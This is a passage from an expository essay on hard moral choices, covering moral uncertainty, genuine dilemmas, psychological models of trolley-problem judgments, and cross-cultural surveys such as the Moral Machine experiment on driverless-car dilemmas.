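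Chang has a better reply, which is that we have authority over the answers to some questions. Suppose you have to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, and after careful thought neither seems worse to you. Then there is no hidden fact about which hurts you more. If that choice can be hard without any ignorance, others can be too. She adds that we don't need to know that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. We only need to be certain enough to act on it, just as a person who is fairly sure that he turned off the kitchen lights needn't go back to check.

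Neither point applies easily to the trolley. Nobody has personal authority over whether one may kill a stranger to save five others. Chang also accepts that higher stakes demand greater certainty. A parent who is only fairly sure that the baby isn't in a hot car should go back. When Thomson changed her mind about the bystander, she thought her earlier view had been mistaken, which would make little sense if the question had no right answer. She may have been wrong about that too, but ignorance of the right answer remains a serious explanation of why some people find the switch case hard.

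On this view, the bystander needs a sensible way to act while he is unsure which moral theory is true. One common proposal is to treat the choice like a bet. He scores each act according to each theory, multiplies each score by his *credence* in that theory (how likely he thinks it is to be true), and adds up the results for each act.

Suppose he gives 60% credence to simple consequentialism and 40% to Thomson's later view that he may not turn the trolley. In the standard switch case, let leaving the switch alone score zero on both theories. By consequentialist lights, turning the trolley scores +4, one point for each life saved on balance. By Thomson's, it scores −R, where R stands for how seriously wrong it is to kill the workman. The total for turning the trolley is

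0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × R = 2.4 − 0.4R.

If R is 2, the total is 1.6 and he should turn the trolley. If R is 10, the total is −1.6 and he should leave it alone. The total is zero when R is 6.

But the bystander has no way to find out what R is. A simple consequentialist doesn't recognise this wrong, and Thomson never measured it in a consequentialist's points. The bystander could treat the wrong as infinite, as some people who believe in an absolute ban on killing might, but then even 1% credence in such a ban would outweigh any number of lives. Or he could stretch the two scales so that the gap between the best and the worst act is the same size on both. With only two acts to choose from, he would then always follow the theory he thinks likelier, and at 60% he would turn the trolley. Yet he would get the same result with five people on the main track or five thousand, although a consequentialist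 thinks the second case vastly more important. The arithmetic is easy once the theories share a scale, but choosing the scale is itself a moral judgment, and the bystander may be just as unsure about that.

### Tossing a coin

A coin toss seems fine when two options are equally good. Chang's *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter proposing that machines hand hard choices back to people, claims that settling a hard choice this way is never "intrinsically permissible", meaning permissible on the basis of how the options compare. If the options are on a par, there is a real difference between them that a coin toss doesn't reflect. Someone may still have an outside reason for tossing a coin, such as saving time.

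Wang thinks that whether a coin toss is an appropriate way to make a hard choice depends on how much is at stake. His low-stakes example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. The choice counts as hard if neither city is better for him and they are not equally good, but he still thinks a coin toss would be entirely appropriate. A coin toss would seem out of place for Sartre's student, who is under pressure to think the matter through and, in doing so, to decide what sort of person to be.

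Wang is more convincing about the holiday. Chang accepts that a person can rationally drift into a legal career because it is the easiest path. If that is acceptable for a whole career, it is hard to see what is wrong with choosing a weekend away by tossing a coin. Chang could reply that a drifter at least chooses one option intentionally, but so does a traveller who tosses the coin and books the flight to Lisbon.

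They agree about grave choices, at least where people are choosing. Wang's explanation is that a random device breaks the link between what the chooser thinks and what happens, and so partly releases him from having to answer for it. The family of a man killed by a diverted trolley would be unlikely to accept a coin toss as an explanation. Yet some life-and-death choices seem to call for a lottery. If a hospital has one heart and two patients with equally good claims to it, drawing lots is fair because it gives each of them the same chance. Chang could accept this fairness as an outside reason without giving up her view.

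### Wrong whatever you do

On all the readings so far, the chooser can do something without acting wrongly, even if he can't tell what it is. People who believe in *genuine moral dilemmas* think that sometimes every option is wrong. In a genuine dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. Plato describes a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. This isn't a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm clearly matters more than returning the weapon on time.

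The hardest case for opponents comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. She can't rank one duty above the other, because she has the same duty to each child.

*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes another argument, from Thomas Nagel, that value has several sources that can't always be compared, so some conflicts between them may have no resolution. But if neither of two reasons defeats the other, it may follow that a person is free to act on either, rather than that he ought to act on both.

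Supporters try to close the gap by looking at how people feel afterwards. In his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires. Someone who finds that two of his beliefs can't both be true gives one up without regret, but someone who can satisfy only one of two desires may still regret not satisfying the other. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire, because the duty a person doesn't fulfil doesn't disappear. The regret, guilt or need to make amends that it leaves behind has come to be called the *moral remainder*.

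The American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus also argued from guilt. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel terrible guilt about the other, and we would think something was wrong with her if she didn't. The next premise is that guilt is appropriate only when a person has done wrong. Since guilt would be appropriate whichever child Sophie saved, it follows that she does wrong either way.

Terrance McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, objected that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because insisting that Sophie should feel guilt, and not only regret, already supposes that she did wrong. Everyone agrees that she should feel something dreadful, but it might be regret. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain and still know that she did the right thing. Fives (2024) makes a related objection,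 that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

Guilt may not require wrongdoing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver, Bill, who kills a boy when the boy's sled skids under his car. Bill did nothing wrong, but it would be hard to understand him if he calmly said that he owed the parents nothing. A bystander who has turned the trolley might visit the workman's family for the rest of his life, and both sides of the debate could explain why. So the moral remainder is good evidence that something of value was lost, but much weaker evidence that someone acted wrongly.

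The case against genuine dilemmas rests on two principles that seem obvious. The first is that "ought" implies "can," so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The second, *agglomeration*, is that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Suppose Sartre's student ought to stay with his mother and ought to join the Free French. By agglomeration, he ought to do both, and since "ought" implies "can," he can do both. But he can't, so either one of the principles is false or he doesn't have both duties.

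Williams gave up agglomeration. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's account of moral conflict but thinks this remedy is too crude. If I ought to feed the cat and ought to post a letter, surely I ought to do both. Beirlaen would keep agglomeration but make it conditional on "ought" implying "can." I would then still have a duty to feed the cat and post the letter, but the student's two duties would not combine into an impossible one.

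That isn't enough to defend genuine dilemmas, because a second argument against them doesn't rely on agglomeration. If the student ought to join the Free French, and joining means leaving his mother, then he ought to leave her. But he also ought to stay, so leaving her is both required and forbidden. A defender must either accept that one act can be both or deny that a duty to do something includes a duty to do whatever it unavoidably involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the principles behind this argument as more basic than the pair in the first.

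Marcus showed that dilemmas don't make a moral code inconsistent. She counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. "Don't kill" and "rescue people in danger" are consistent in this sense, since there could be a world without runaway trolleys. This is a good defence of the rules, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide whether to pull the switch.

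Opponents usually say that Sophie's duty is to save one child *or* the other. This seems right for a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers, since hardly anyone would say he wronged the other. It is less plausible when every option involves doing something normally forbidden, such as naming a child for a guard to kill. The tram driver in Foot's example is in a similar position. Foot's advice to do the lesser injury seems a complete answer when he must hit either five people or one. But it doesn't help him choose when there is one person on each track, and a believer in genuine dilemmas would say that he wrongs whichever one he hits.

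Much of the dispute depends on what "wrong" means. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, considers an act wrong if blame or guilt is appropriate for it, and observes that the less the word implies, the less it matters whether genuine dilemmas exist. If "wrong" means only that there was a serious moral objection to the act, then in many choices every option is wrong, and we can still ask which is less bad. Survey participants who call an act impermissible and yet say that it should be done may be thinking this way. But if "wrong" means that the person deserves blame, then Sophie would deserve blame for a situation that the guard created, which is very hard to believe.

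## How do people weigh the values when they have to choose?

Psychologists disagree about how people decide in trolley-style dilemmas. According to the best-known theory, an emotional aversion to hurting someone competes with a deliberate count of lives. Other researchers think that people learn to dislike certain acts, that they generally prefer to do nothing, or that they intuitively balance one value against another. The disagreement matters for interpreting surveys, because two people can give the same answer for very different reasons.

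### Emotion against calculation

Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, wanted to know why most people would turn the trolley but not push the man. They suspected that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch. They had undergraduates judge 60 dilemmas while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked blood oxygen in their brains, a rough sign of which areas are more active. They ran the experiment twice, with nine students each time.

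They called a moral dilemma *personal* if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely divert an existing threat. The second condition parallels Thomson's exemption. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge, stealing organs and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included the switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet. For comparison, the students also answered non-moral questions, such as whether to travel by bus or train.

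Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in some areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, the students also took longer to approve of a personal violation than to reject one, but the other kinds of question showed no such difference. Greene's team compared the delay to the difficulty of naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. They concluded that people who approve of pushing must first overcome an emotional reaction.

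This work grew into the *dual-process theory* of moral judgment. According to this theory, automatic emotional responses usually lead people to refuse the sacrifice, and controlled reasoning usually leads them to accept it. A follow-up by Greene's team, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), looked at difficult personal cases, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find and kill a whole group. Brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control were more active when people considered these cases.

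Some of the early evidence has not held up. McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 reaction times and found that the delay disappeared when they excluded a few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants approved of the act. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, accepted that the reanalysis had overturned his reading of the data, but not that it refuted the theory.

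*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reviews later research. In one experiment, participants gave the first answer that came to mind and then a considered one. If people have to reason their way to accepting the sacrifice, most of those who end up accepting it should have refused at first. But people accepted it both times in about 74% of cases, and switched from refusing to accepting in only 11%. So in about seven in eight of the cases where people finally accepted the sacrifice, they had accepted it from the start.

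If accepting the sacrifice takes effort, distraction should also make people less likely to accept it. In a 2008 experiment, Greene's team had people watch for the digit 5 in a moving stream of numbers while they judged dilemmas. The task slowed people who approved of the sacrifice but not those who refused, and about as many people approved as without it. A later study with over 1,400 participants found that neither distraction nor time pressure changed how often people approved. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found practically no link between intelligence and approval in three studies with 675 participants (a correlation of −0.02).

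Another objection to the brain scans is that most brain areas do several jobs, so activity in an area linked to emotion doesn't prove that a person was feeling anything in particular. Quinlan and Cohen add that the 2001 scans compared different kinds of dilemma, not people who gave different answers to the same dilemma.

Studies of patients with brain injuries provide better evidence that emotion matters. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, cites studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. These patients had weaker emotional responses and were far more likely to approve of the sacrifice. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory, were far more likely to refuse. Such patients are rare, and one of the best-known studies included only six. Greene now accepts that neither approval nor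 refusal reliably comes first, but he still thinks that different processes produce them.

Guy Kahane's *On the Wrong Track* (2012) separates the theory's claim that automatic processing produces refusals from its claim that controlled reasoning produces acceptance. Either could be true without the other. Evidence from the patients supports a version of the first claim, but the experiments on speed, distraction and intelligence give little support to the second. According to *Dual processes and moral conflict*, a 2017 paper by Białek and De Neys, people who refuse also seem to take some account of the numbers without having to work them out. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people consider the numbers only through controlled reasoning.

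### Disliking the act and forecasting the outcome

The psychologist Fiery Cushman described the two processes in terms of learning. People can attach a value directly to an act, based on how similar acts turned out before. A child who gets into trouble for hitting comes to feel bad about hitting, and still feels bad about it later, even when hitting would do some good. Researchers call this *model-free* learning because it doesn't involve predicting what will happen next. People can also predict what an act will cause and judge the result, which is *model-based*.

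Pushing a man off a bridge resembles many acts that people have learned to avoid since childhood, so it feels wrong whatever the consequences. People have learned no such aversion to hitting a switch. Both acts are expected to kill one person and save five, so without the learned aversion people would presumably treat them alike. Both the aversion and the comparison of outcomes involve emotion, since the number of deaths wouldn't matter to someone who didn't care whether people died.

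In 2012, Cushman and colleagues had volunteers carry out pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face. The volunteers knew the acts were harmless, but their blood vessels still tightened (a sign of stress) more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made equally strenuous nonviolent movements. So violent acts can be unpleasant to perform even when people expect no harm. But firing a fake gun may make people imagine a real shot, so thoughts of the outcome could still be involved.

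Greene has adopted much of Cushman's account. It explains why damage to the hippocampus makes people less willing to accept the sacrifice, if these patients find it harder to picture outcomes and rely instead on how they feel about the act. It has more difficulty explaining why some people object even to the trapdoor version of the footbridge case, since hardly anyone has learned from experience to avoid operating trapdoors. The account can explain their objection only if aversion to familiar violence spreads to unfamiliar ways of killing.

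### Three influences on one answer

Patil and colleagues (2021) point out that someone who accepts the sacrifice may be good at reasoning or may simply be less troubled by causing harm. A refusal could likewise come from respect for the rule against killing or from a general reluctance to get involved. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed the *CNI model*, published in 2017, to separate some of these influences. It has three parameters, each between 0 and 1.

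- **C** is sensitivity to consequences, the probability that a person does whatever has the better outcome.
- **N** is sensitivity to norms, the probability that she follows the relevant moral rule if consequences haven't already settled her answer.
- **I** is a general preference for inaction, the probability that she does nothing if neither consequences nor the rule has settled it.

Suppose that a rule forbids acting but acting would do more good, as on the footbridge. There are two ways in which she could end up acting. Consequences may settle her answer, with probability C. Or neither consequences nor the rule settles it and she doesn't fall back on inaction, with probability (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Altogether,

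P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

If C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5, the probability that she acts is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.51.

A man with C = 0.02, N = 0 and I = 0.5 barely responds to consequences and ignores rules. His probability of acting is 0.02 + 0.98 × 1 × 0.5, which is also 0.51. She is responding to two moral considerations that pull in opposite directions, while his choice is almost random. Researchers could not tell them apart using only dilemmas of this type, however many they used.

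Gawronski's team therefore write four versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting does more good than harm and whether a rule forbids or requires acting. A rule can require action when, for example, someone else is about to do the forbidden thing and the participant could stop them. The model gives the two imaginary people these probabilities of acting.

| Moral rule | Effect of acting | Woman (C = 0.3, N = 0.4, I = 0.5) | Man (C = 0.02, N = 0, I = 0.5) |
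|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | More good than harm | 51% | 51% |
| Forbids acting | More harm than good | 21% | 49% |
| Requires acting | More good than harm | 79% | 51% |
| Requires acting | More harm than good | 49% | 49% |

Her probability varies by 58 percentage points across the table, while his varies by only two. Researchers can estimate the three parameters from a set of answers like this.

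The accuracy of the estimates depends on the model's assumptions. Quinlan and Cohen object that the model does not allow for mistakes. If someone tries to save the most lives but misjudges which option does so, the model classifies her as insensitive to consequences on that occasion. It also attributes each answer to a single influence, so it cannot represent someone who weighs five lives against the rule and finds that the lives only just outweigh it.

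### When people may choose a compromise

The trolley cases don't allow compromises, such as breaking the workman's leg to save three of the five. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) devised a dilemma that does in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. Country A is certain to defeat country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die, all of them conscripts. If it bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, who never wanted the war, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also bomb less. For every four civilians it kills, about six fewer soldiers die.

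The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered all 21 again after a change in who had been willing to take part in the war. The instructions encouraged them to report what they *felt* was right, even if they thought something else. In at least one of the two rounds, 71% chose an intermediate amount of bombing. These people took an intermediate option 58% of the time when there was one, far too often to be explained by accidental clicks. On average, participants also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death would save more of them.

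People might still pick compromises more or less at random. To check, Guzmán and colleagues used the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test from economics that detects contradictions among a participant's choices.

1. In one war, 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians are at risk. She saves all the soldiers and spares no civilians. She could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers.
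2. In another war, 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians are at risk. She spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers. She could have saved all 7 million soldiers and spared no civilians.
3. Her first choice implies that saving 6 million soldiers alone is at least as good as saving 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. It must then be better than saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians.
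4. Her second choice implies that saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians is at least as good as saving 7 million soldiers alone. It must then be better than saving 6 million soldiers alone, which contradicts step 3.

Over 21 versions, a participant can contradict herself up to 152 times. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions. The median was 45 for simulated participants who reacted to the numbers as real people did on average, but whose answers were each drawn independently. In the round where neither soldiers nor civilians had wanted the war, 71% of real participants had no contradictions. Even among those who chose compromises, 59% had none.

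Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. For the round in which nobody had wanted the war, it is very close to

rightness = √(0.61 × civilians spared) + √(0.39 × soldiers saved),

with both numbers in millions. The weights show that civilians counted for more than soldiers. Because of the square roots, each further million of the same group adds less than the million before, which favours mixed outcomes. Applied to the war described above, the formula gives these scores.

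| Bombing | Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Half | 2 | 3 | 2.19 |
| Full | 0 | 6 | 1.53 |

The compromise scores best by a wide margin, but an ordinary two-option dilemma would leave it out. Someone who weighed lives in this way would then choose no bombing by a tiny margin, and an experimenter would score her answer as deontological. If there were 7 million soldiers instead of 6 million, full bombing would score 1.65 and she would switch to it, the answer scored as utilitarian. She would seem to have changed moral theories, even though her values had stayed the same and she disliked both options. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 study of AI advisers in military decisions, also objects that yes-or-no dilemmas fail to capture finer trade-offs.

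The formula describes an average, but 367 participants across the two rounds gave the same extreme answer every time. Still, the average weights shifted in a way that makes moral sense. The weight on civilians fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can make compromise judgments. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had earlier described the emotional ban on killing as an alarm, which can't be weighed against anything else. They also argued that no version of his theory explains why the compromises are so consistent. They are right about the alarm, because someone with an absolute ban on bombing civilians would not settle for killing 2 million of them.

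Their claim about the mechanism is less secure. Guzmán and colleagues think an unconscious system must do the weighing, because nobody could consciously keep track of the 435 possible comparisons between outcomes. But people can be consistent without remembering their earlier answers. If the options formed a continuous range, someone could easily decide to choose the midpoint between the two extremes every time, and she would never contradict herself. That rule can't explain the choices of the average participant, who responded to how many soldiers each civilian death would save, but a slightly more flexible rule might. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes another mechanism: people use mental shortcuts to approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach if they could negotiate. Soldiers and civilians could easily agree on a compromise, so this mechanism could also lead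 people to choose one.

People making real decisions are also seldom told how many lives in one group would be lost for each life saved in another, as *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) points out. Guzmán's participants could balance the numbers because they were given them.

### Wording, order and doing nothing

People can reasonably consider whether soldiers volunteered, but their answers also shift for reasons few of them would defend. Petrinovich and O'Neill found in 1996 that people agreed more readily with throwing the switch when the question mentioned the five who would be saved than when it mentioned the one who would die, even though the facts were the same in both versions.

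The order of the cases also affects people's judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2012 that people who considered pushing the man before the switch were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The effect was about as large in professional philosophers as in other people, and the order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This adds to the doubts about using delicate judgments, such as some of Kamm's, as evidence for a principle.

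Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. Vaccinating would mean fewer deaths as long as the vaccine killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many people refused to vaccinate unless its risk was well below that. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm allowed by not acting. In the switch case, this bias favours letting the trolley run on.

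Whether this reluctance to act is a bias is partly a philosophical question. If Foot was right about negative duties, some reluctance is justified when acting would mean killing one person to save others. Refusing the vaccine is a better example of a mistake, because the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. Parents who refuse a vaccine with a risk of 8 in 10,000 leave their own child in greater danger.

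Other influences correspond to distinctions that philosophers draw deliberately. Guzmán and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found harm less acceptable if it fell on someone other than the person choosing, if it was a means rather than a side effect, or if the victim would otherwise have escaped it. The doctrine of double effect is based on the second distinction. So when a new description changes something that matters, a shift in people's answers doesn't show that they are confused.

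### Imagined and real choices

People who imagine a trolley dilemma have no time limit and nothing to lose. In an experiment that Quinlan and Cohen describe, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave people what looked like a real choice. Each participant faced an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The researchers said that the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. Another group only read a description of the same situation.

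Of the people who read the description, 34% said they would leave the five to be shocked, but only 16% of those in front of the cages did so. The participants had filled in questionnaires beforehand, some of which measured how willing they were to accept sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas. Their scores did not predict what they did in the laboratory.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets interpreted pressing the button as a sign of genuine concern for the greater good. Quinlan and Cohen think the results can be explained without any change in people's moral reasoning. Perhaps everyone weighs the options in the same way, and a real button and countdown make people readier to act. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also resembles the switch case more than the footbridge case, and a brief shock to a mouse is very different from a human death, so it doesn't show that more people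 would push the man than say they would.

When the victim is human and the person choosing stands to gain, people can do less to prevent harm than hypothetical answers suggest. In 2012, FeldmanHall and colleagues let participants either keep money or give some of it up to spare another person painful electric shocks. People who believed the shocks were real kept more of the money than people who only imagined the choice. When the researchers described the imaginary situation in more detail, the answers moved closer to what people did. People did more to reduce the total harm than the hypothetical answers suggested in the mouse study, but less when money was at stake, so no single correction to questionnaire answers will predict behaviour.

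## How far do people agree in their choices?

People in different countries largely agree about which sacrifices are easier to accept, but they agree less about whether to make a particular sacrifice. Surveys provide little evidence about whether people who make the same choice do so for the same reasons.

### The same order in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. On the Moral Machine website, participants saw the cases in random order, with drawings and a description in one of ten languages, and were asked what "the man in blue" should do in each. The researchers kept only people who answered all three questions, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

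On average across the countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. Earlier studies had found the contrast between the switch and the footbridge in at least 30 countries, but the gap between the switch and the loop is small and harder to detect. The extra track in the loop case, which Thomson thought unimportant, evidently matters to some people.

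The same order can hold in every country without holding for every person. If 81% would turn the trolley and 51% would push the man, at least 30% would turn the trolley but not push the man. The other 70% could all give the same answer in both cases.

The footbridge figure is also surprisingly high, considering that only 22% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured pushing. Awad and colleagues cite research in which acceptance of such sacrifices had risen over several decades, to between about 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. Their own sample may also have raised the figure, so it would be rash to conclude that half the world would push the man. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college, and as a group they leaned to the left and were not very religious.

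The researchers suggest that an order found everywhere probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. Cultures can also share norms, and all of them prohibit some kinds of killing.

### What varies between countries

The gap between the switch and the loop was similar in countries with large samples. The gap between the loop and the footbridge varied much more, and it varied most among the countries with the largest samples, where chance is least likely to be the cause. Support for pushing averaged 51% and varied widely between countries, so the majority must have supported it in some countries and opposed it in others.

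People in China and Japan were much less willing to make the sacrifices than people in the United States. But people in the United States were among the most willing in the West, and people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Earlier studies that compared only these countries may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

Awad's team looked for an explanation in *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other experiments had found that people have less trust in someone who accepts the sacrifice in a trolley case. Where relational mobility is low, losing a friend's trust matters more because friends are hard to replace, so people may avoid saying the sacrifice is acceptable, or even believing it. In the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, it correlated with willingness to sacrifice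 at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

This explanation is plausible but far from established. The Asian countries account for most of the correlation, since the others nearly all score high on both measures. The experiments on trust took place in Western societies, so nobody had shown that accepting the sacrifice makes a person less trusted where relational mobility is low. Awad and colleagues also admit that one could have predicted the opposite. Where people change friends easily, they have to compete to be chosen, which might make them more careful not to seem untrustworthy.

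### A replication with stricter checks

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated Greene's 2009 experiments, this time with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They tested whether *personal force*, killing somebody with one's own physical effort, makes a sacrifice less acceptable everywhere, and whether it matters more when the death is a means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. Each participant rated two dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), one about a trolley and one about people on a speedboat and others drowning in the sea.

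Personal force lowered the ratings in all three groups of countries. In the trolley dilemmas, the drop was 0.85 points in the Eastern group, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Whether the death was a means or a side effect also affected the ratings in every group. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that the sacrifice was more acceptable in the switch case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries.

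The evidence was weaker for the combined effect. The team measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, and counted only a factor above 10 as strong. For the trolley dilemmas, the factor was about 150 billion in the Western group, 9.4 in the Southern and 0.6 in the Eastern. So in the Western group, personal force clearly mattered more when the death was a means, but the results for the other two groups were inconclusive.

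This doesn't show that people in those countries think differently. The researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who failed an attention check, found the material confusing or already knew about such dilemmas, and these rules removed 81% of the sample. They needed 1,800 people per group for this test but had only 690 in the Southern group and 323 in the Eastern. When they included everyone, the evidence from the trolley dilemmas became strong in all three groups. The speedboat results remained inconclusive in the East and South, perhaps because some people there struggled with a story written for Americans.

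Both surveys reached mainly young, educated people with internet access. The few studies of small rural communities have mixed results. According to the same review, Indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to choose the sacrifice. However, *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) found high acceptance of it among subsistence farmers in Nicaragua.

### How the Moral Machine generated its dilemmas

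The same website's main purpose was to ask about driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed and it must either stay on course or swerve. Either choice kills one group and spares another, and the participant clicks on the outcome she prefers. Researchers have since given such scenarios to language models.

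The site used 20 characters, including children, elderly people, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The experiment studied nine attributes, listed here from largest to smallest effect on people's choices.

| Attribute | Comparison | Spared more often |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans and pets | Humans |
| Number | A group and the same group with extra members | The larger group |
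| Age | Younger and older characters | The younger |
| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally and illegally | Those crossing legally |
| Status | Executives and homeless people | Executives |
| Fitness | Fitter and less fit characters | The fitter |
| Gender | Women and men | Women |
| Role | Pedestrians and passengers | Pedestrians |
| Action | Those who live if the car stays on course and those who live if it swerves | Those who live if it stays on course |

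A session had 13 scenarios. Twelve covered six of the attributes (species, number, age, status, fitness and gender), with two scenarios for each, and the last was completely random. To make a gender scenario, for example, the computer picked one to five female characters and put the matching male characters in the other group. It then chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the first group, the second or neither was in the car, and whether the pedestrians had a green light, a red light or no signal. These three choices allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each pairing, which brings the number of possible scenarios to about 26 million.

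Both groups were the same size except in the number scenarios and the random one. Participants therefore rarely had to choose between one child and three elderly people, so the site's main results don't show how many elderly people they would sacrifice for a child.

### Calculating the effect of one attribute

The researchers measured each attribute's *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the probability that people spare a younger group minus the probability that they spare an older one, averaged over the other attributes.

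Here is an invented example with only two attributes, age and action. A hundred people see a car that will kill the older group unless it swerves, and 80 of them let it stay on course. Another hundred see a car that will kill the younger group unless it swerves, and 70 make it swerve. The percentages spared are as follows.

| Group | When staying on course spares them | When swerving spares them |
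|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 70% |
| Older | 30% | 20% |

1. The average for the younger group is (80 + 70) / 2 = 75%.
2. The average for the older group is (30 + 20) / 2 = 25%.
3. The effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.
4. The same answers also give the effect of action. People spare the group that lives if the car stays on course (80 + 30) / 2 = 55% of the time, and the group that lives if it swerves (70 + 20) / 2 = 45% of the time. The effect is 0.10 in favour of staying on course.

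The site didn't show every combination equally often, so the researchers weighted the answers to stop the commoner combinations from dominating the averages.

In the real data, the effect of age was 0.49 and the effect of action was 0.06. Since one group always lives and the other dies, an effect of 0.49 means that people spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. An effect of 0.06 means that they preferred staying on course by only 53% to 47%.

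An average like this doesn't show how many people hold a view. An effect of 0.50 could mean that three-quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, or that half always spare the young and the other half ignore age.

The size of the effect also depends on which pairs people see. The main analysis left out scenarios with two similar groups, such as men against men. Awad and colleagues expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender but leave the effect of number unchanged. So age and number had nearly equal effects partly because of the study's design.

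### Strong preferences and three groups of countries

People's three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. When single characters were compared with an ordinary adult, people were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, and they were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

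Nearly half a million participants reported their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, male and female participants both spared women more often than men, though the margin was smaller among male participants.

The researchers calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, then grouped countries with similar results. This produced three clusters.

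- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

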